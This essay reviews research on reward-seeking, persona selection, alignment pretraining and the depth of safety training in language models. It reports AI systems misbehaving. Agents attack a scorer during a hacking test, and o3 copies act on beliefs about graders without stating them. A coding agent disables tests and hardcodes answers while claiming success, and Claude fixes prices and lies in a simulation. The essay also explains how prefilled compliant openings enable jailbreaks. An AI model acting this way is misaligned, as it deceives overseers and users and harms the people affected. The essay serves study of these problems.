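Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the research organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed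 that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. A habit of copying answers would not explain why they continued the attack. But nobody changed the agents' beliefs to see whether the attack would stop, and an agent interested in the scorer might want to pass its task or might value reward for its own sake. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

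A model's stated reasoning can understate or overstate how much a grader influences its actions. In targeted tests on two copies of the model from the o3 run, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. The models evidently acted on some beliefs about graders without writing them down. A model can also mention a grader and then ignore it, and its use of the word "reward" may be loose shorthand for doing well or an imitation of how people write about AI. Researchers can still use written reasoning to find possible motives, then test them by changing what the model believes.

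### Habits and flexible pursuit

The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but doubts that this explains their faults in everyday use. The post distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus tends to oversell its results, and keeps doing so even though users can easily get it to agree that they dislike this. A model that aimed to please the user, or even a careless judge, would stop. This fits the table's prediction that a habit will persist after it is no longer rewarded.

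One of the metagaming post's authors replied that this gives too much weight to one person's experience, and that models regularly reward-hack in ordinary coding work. nostalgebraist agreed that they might, and said that how often people see it depends on how they use the models. The two positions are close on that point. The same model could pursue a score flexibly in situations that resemble its training and show only leftover habits elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as varying with the kind of input.

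Other readers questioned whether the distinction is sharp. One argued that more varied training would make reflexes more sophisticated and responsive to their surroundings, until they were hard to distinguish from the pursuit of a goal. Another pointed out that a flexible reward-seeker should also try attacks such as jailbreaks on the AI judges that score its conversational manner, and that no laboratory seems to have reported this. The lack of reports is only weak evidence against flexible reward-seeking, since a model may lack the skill or may never have tried such an attack in training.

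A third reader thought that long, unsupervised work might matter rather than grading. Most graded episodes in training are long and unsupervised, while people who use a coding agent tend to check on it often and correct it. This reader had left an agent alone with a few hundred tests. The agent reported success, but the reader found that it had disabled 15 tests and written the expected answers into the code for 10 others. Neither this story nor the Hugging Face attack can separate the effect of expecting a grade from the effect of working for hours without supervision. Researchers could separate them by giving agents long and short tasks, each with and without a believable grader, and comparing how often they cheat.

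## Whether lasting human-derived dispositions are a reason for confidence

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour and still leave that behaviour recognisably human. Its misbehaviour can resemble that of people who cheat on tests, flatter examiners or switch off alarms that keep ringing. If a misbehaving model draws on such habits, researchers at least know roughly what to look for, and some take this as a reason for confidence.

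The most developed theory behind that view comes from Anthropic. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They present this as an older idea, which they name and test against the evidence.

### One character out of many

To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a base model has to keep track of what each knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. The model learns personas from text about real people, fictional characters, and both real and invented AI systems.

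The LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. By Bayes' rule, applied earlier to LIMA's examples, training then favours the personas most likely to have given the response in that example.

Suppose a base model assigns 50% probability to a careful tutor, 45% to a careless clerk and 5% to a cheat who works honestly whenever someone might check. The tutor and the cheat would each write a correct solution to the baker's exercise 80% of the time, and the clerk 20%. Training on one correct solution raises the tutor's probability to 75% and the cheat's to 7.5%, and lowers the clerk's to 17%. After many more such examples, the clerk's probability is close to zero, the tutor's is 91% and the cheat's is 9%.

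The persona selection theory allows that post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it. The theory is therefore mainly about dispositions, and it could be right even if the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong about abilities.

### Evidence for persona selection

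Emergent misalignment fits the theory, since someone who secretly adds security holes to code is more likely than most people to be malicious. A harmless version of the experiment is clearer evidence. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another team trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

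Models also describe themselves in ways their developers had no reason to reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining sugar cravings. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal.

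Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, supports the theory too. OpenAI's toxic persona feature also responds to immoral characters in pretraining text. Another team found a direction in models' activations that marks the Assistant's identity. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. If what a model learned in pretraining is easier to interpret than what it learned later, researchers will mostly find what it learned in pretraining.

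A commenter on *the persona selection model* at LessWrong objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if training on it had left models well behaved, supporters could have said that the model had adopted a careless persona. A proponent replied that the security holes in the training data looked deliberate, and that the bird names would be much harder to explain away. The commenter agreed about the birds but still wanted predictions made in advance. That seems reasonable, because a theory that allows so many characters can fit many results after the fact.

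### Agency outside the Assistant

Persona selection would be most reassuring if the Assistant's character explained everything the system does. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does. The network might be a simulator with no aims of its own, like an operating system running a program. Or it might be an alien agent that plays the Assistant only while doing so suits its purposes, which people in the field picture as a monster called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask.

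A mechanism that switches between characters is simpler than a shoggoth, but it could also lead a model to deceive users. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying, and a researcher looking inside the model for a dishonest character might not find one.

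One experiment counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the model would get an easy probability problem, and if it landed tails, the model would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. Continuing the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Either the Assistant's traits had spread to other characters or the network had acquired preferences of its own, and Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which.

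Marks and colleagues are also unsure what heavier reinforcement learning will do. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch show that RL can produce skilled, goal-directed play without a human character to imitate. The researchers suggest that language models might be different because post-training may teach them little that is fundamentally new, and because reusing a simulated character is an easy way to satisfy the training objective.

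They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. The evidence for it is already mixed. One study they cite found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but another found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The second reason could fail if developers trained models for work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. But text about today's chatbots will give future models a more detailed AI character to imitate.

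The argument from human-derived dispositions to confidence in reasoning models needs three premises.

### Premise 1: a model's aims stay within the human range

To the extent that persona selection is correct, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment rather than unpredictable alien drives. Some other writers on AI safety think that a system that gets its abilities by imitation also gets roughly human motives, while one that gets them by RL becomes ruthless in pursuit of reward. They also think today's models are mostly decent because imitation still supplies most of their abilities.

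But human dispositions include deceit and cruelty, and the pretraining data also contains stories about murderous machines. In a simulation where it had to run a business for maximum profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Many people have done the same, so a disposition can come from humans and still harm customers.

Training may also select the wrong persona. In the baker's exercise example, no number of correct solutions could distinguish the tutor from the cheat, because both would write them. Developers would have to include situations where the two behave differently. If a faulty checker rewards the cheat in those situations, outcome-based RL will favour the cheat.

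Human motives may also have different effects in a system with more than human ability. A resentful employee gets tired, fears being caught and needs other people's help, but an AI system with the same resentment might run as thousands of copies and have none of these limits. Marks and colleagues point out that few fictional characters coordinate with many copies of themselves or are comfortable with being switched off or modified. Pretraining therefore gives a model few examples of how a decent person would behave in its position, which is one reason Marks and colleagues want developers to write some.

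With enough RL, a model might develop dispositions that no human has. Some LessWrong contributors explain this worry with an imaginary model that has learned to predict three people: rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers makes the model more likely to answer like Bob or Alice and less likely to answer like Larry. A small amount of RL might do much the same. But the reward doesn't depend on whether any of the three would have given the answer, so heavy RL could produce strategies that none of them would use. It could also combine one person's brilliance with another's ruthlessness in a way that no real person does. The contributors see it as a warning sign that RL can make chains of thought harder to read. Their argument doesn't specify how much RL this would take, so we can't use it to judge whether current models are close to that point.

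A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* quoted a passage from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the next few years of AI, that describes a more gradual change. In it, training on long tasks distorts the Assistant without replacing it. Its idea of honesty comes to allow convenient turns of phrase, and gathering resources, which began as a way of helping users, becomes an aim in itself. In the discussion that followed, a defender of persona selection compared this to how a bat's wing and a horse's leg evolved from the same ancestral limb but look and work very differently. If RL changes the Assistant in this way, its human origin doesn't guarantee that it will stay human-like.

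### Premise 2: a model's reasoning stays readable

People who think imitation still dominates point out that the models' chain of thought is mostly readable, though it can be odd. Outcome-based RL usually rewards only the result, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in good English. They argue that if RL had transformed these models, their reasoning would by now look like strings of unrelated tokens.

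Marks and colleagues are more cautious about whether the chain of thought will stay readable. Their persona selection theory predicts that it will if the model treats it as the Assistant's thinking, but makes no clear prediction if the model treats it only as a working area for computing the Assistant's answer. They don't know which of these is true.

Readable reasoning can also leave out what matters. A mathematician may reach a new idea through hunches she can't put into words, then write it up in standard terms. Similarly, a model's internal computation could change a great deal while its text stayed intelligible. Words could gradually change meaning, or the model could omit considerations that affected its answer, as copies of o3 did when they acted on beliefs about graders without writing them down. The model might also keep using English only because it is an efficient way to work through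 problems, in which case its continued use would be weak evidence about how much RL has changed the model.

The design of future models may matter more than any of this. Current models carry much of their reasoning from one step to the next as written text, partly because this design makes pretraining on huge datasets efficient. If RL takes up a larger share of the computing budget, developers will have less reason to keep this design and might prefer models that pass lists of numbers from step to step, which people couldn't read.

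### Premise 3: evidence from chat models carries over

Marks and colleagues don't state this premise, but one of their remarks comes close. They did not find that persona selection predicted assistants' behavior less well after developers substantially scaled up post-training during 2025. They describe this as an intuitive impression and also think it plausible that the theory will become much less useful.

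How far the evidence carries over depends partly on how much RL has shaped current models, and people in forum discussions disagree widely about this. Some now see frontier models as RL systems that merely started out as text predictors. They cite coding skills well beyond what they would expect from imitating the pretraining data, and noticeably different personalities in models from different companies. Others point to how little information the rewards contain. They estimate that with 1,000 tokens per rollout, RL would have to make up 99.9% of training to provide as many learning signals as pretraining. A common objection to this figure is that an RL update adjusts the probability of every token in the rollout, even though the tokens all share one reward.

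A made-up example shows how lopsided the comparison can look. Suppose random tokens would solve a task with a probability of 10^−100, a base model solves it 0.1% of the time, and RL raises that to 90%. In bits, the two steps are

log₂(10^−3 / 10^−100) ≈ 322 and log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10

By this measure, pretraining accounts for nearly all the improvement, but the last 10 bits turn an unreliable model into a useful one. These figures also measure only ability.

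Anthropic's reward-hacking model is more direct evidence against the premise, because it behaved well in chat but not in tasks with tools, where reasoning models do much of their work.

### Adding stories about AI to pretraining

All three premises depend on what a model picks up in pretraining lasting. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, with different amounts of text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web data, and another on web data with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

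The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the synthetic documents described similar situations. The team wrote no matching documents for the other 1,503. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned option:

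| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results for scenarios without matching documents are better evidence, because each matched scenario had about 2,800 documents of each kind based on it. Stories of good AI greatly reduced misaligned choices even in the unmatched scenarios, while stories of bad AI had no effect there. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. The good stories often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, and a model trained on almost no text about AI may not have learned what is wrong with that option.

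All four models then had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option in 34% of the matched scenarios, while the model whose training data included stories of good AI chose it in 9%. Most of the second model's advantage lasted, though it shrank from 36 percentage points to 25.

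The good stories still worked when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last billion tokens before post-training. The final rate was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the stories were present throughout. Adding them lowered the models' scores on seven tests of ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

The bad stories had less predictable effects. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Perhaps clear examples of bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The harm did last in some versions where the team added the stories later. Pretraining data can therefore have lasting effects, but not always in the expected direction.

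Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting as an agent, and the team trained each model only once. Most importantly for reasoning models, the post-training included no outcome-based RL. The team also found that the good stories did not protect models from emergent misalignment when later training used narrowly harmful examples. Good dispositions from pretraining may therefore last through ordinary chat training but not through training that rewards misconduct.

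### Drifting back towards the base model

The persistence of pretraining can also work against safety. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end. When something pulls on the chain, the stiffest spring stretches least. In their theory, a dataset's size plays the part of stiffness, and the stretch is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset:

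dataset size × change in KL divergence ≈ the same for every dataset

If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and safety training used 1 billion, the ratio is 10,000 to 1. Further training that moved the model 0.0001 nats away from its pretraining data would then move it 1 nat away from its safety data. The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but real training goes through them one after another.

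In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.167 from the third copy back to the first and 0.235 from the first to the third. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model tends to return to its earlier state.

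In the second experiment, which is closer to the safety question, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models getting close to their pretrained behaviour. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was also faster for larger models (the sizes compared ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and for models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and proposes that the examples a safe model is least likely to produce do the most to push it back towards its pretrained behaviour.

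Some of this may happen simply because fine-tuning easily undoes whatever a model learned last, whether or not the model tends to return to its pretrained behavior. When OpenAI repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on a little secure code, the model returned to its post-trained behavior, not its base model's. Ji and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on small models, so it is unclear whether models would show the same elasticity after heavy RL.

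If elasticity is real, it gives little reason for confidence. A model that returns to its pretrained behaviour acts in a human-like way, but it also loses the restraint its developers added. In these experiments, the human-derived dispositions that lasted were often unsafe.

### How deep safety training goes

The shifts in refusal words between base and chat models suggested that safety training can be shallow. In a 2024 paper that Ji and colleagues cite, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and others later found that much of a chat model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its answer.

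Persona selection explains why those tokens matter so much. An answer that begins with "Sure, I'm happy to help you" is probably one in which the Assistant helps, so the model continues in that way. Marks and colleagues note that many jailbreaks depend on this. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request that way only 1% of the time, but then complies in 95% of those cases. Ordinary users will get a harmful answer about 1% of the time. Someone who can write the opening words for the model will get one 95% of the time, without changing its weights.

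Safety training can evidently affect more than the Assistant's opening words, at least for extremely harmful content. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, without presenting it as a conversation. A pure text predictor would probably have continued the instructions. Claude always changed the subject, even though it wasn't answering a user and so had no occasion to open with a refusal.

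### Safe answers with unsafe reasoning

Safety in reasoning models can also be shallow when it covers only the final answer. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "superficial safety alignment" for a model that gives a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. If a user asks how to make a weapon, such a model might work out the method in its chain of thought and then decline to share it, but anyone who could read the reasoning would still have the method.

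The team's remedy, called CRAFT, uses the same RL algorithm as DeepSeek-R1 but adds rewards based on the model's activations. They found that safe and unsafe reasoning produce clearly different patterns of activation, with cases that need a second look mostly in between. One reward encourages reasoning that falls in the safe region, and another encourages safe answers. A third rewards agreement between the two:

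consistency reward = 1 − |safety of the reasoning − safety of the answer|

If the reasoning is 20% likely to be safe, judging by the activations, and a separate checker rates the answer 90% safe, the reward is 0.3. The reward is 1 if both figures are 90%, but also if both are 10%, so the method needs the other two rewards as well. Luo and colleagues applied the method to two small reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and report average improvements of 82.1% in the safety of the reasoning and 89.6% in the safety of the answers.

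Luo and colleagues define unsafe reasoning broadly. In their main example, a user asks for an anonymous letter calling a colleague's biracial marriage disgusting. They classify the model's reasoning as unsafe when the model repeats the insult but also condemns it as discriminatory. A model may need to name a harm in order to recognise it, and penalising this could teach it to leave the subject out of its reasoning without changing how it decides. Luo and colleagues base the reward on the model's activations as well as its text, which makes this concealment harder. But RL would also favour unsafe reasoning that the network reading those activations wrongly scores as safe, just as it favours cheating that a monitor misses.
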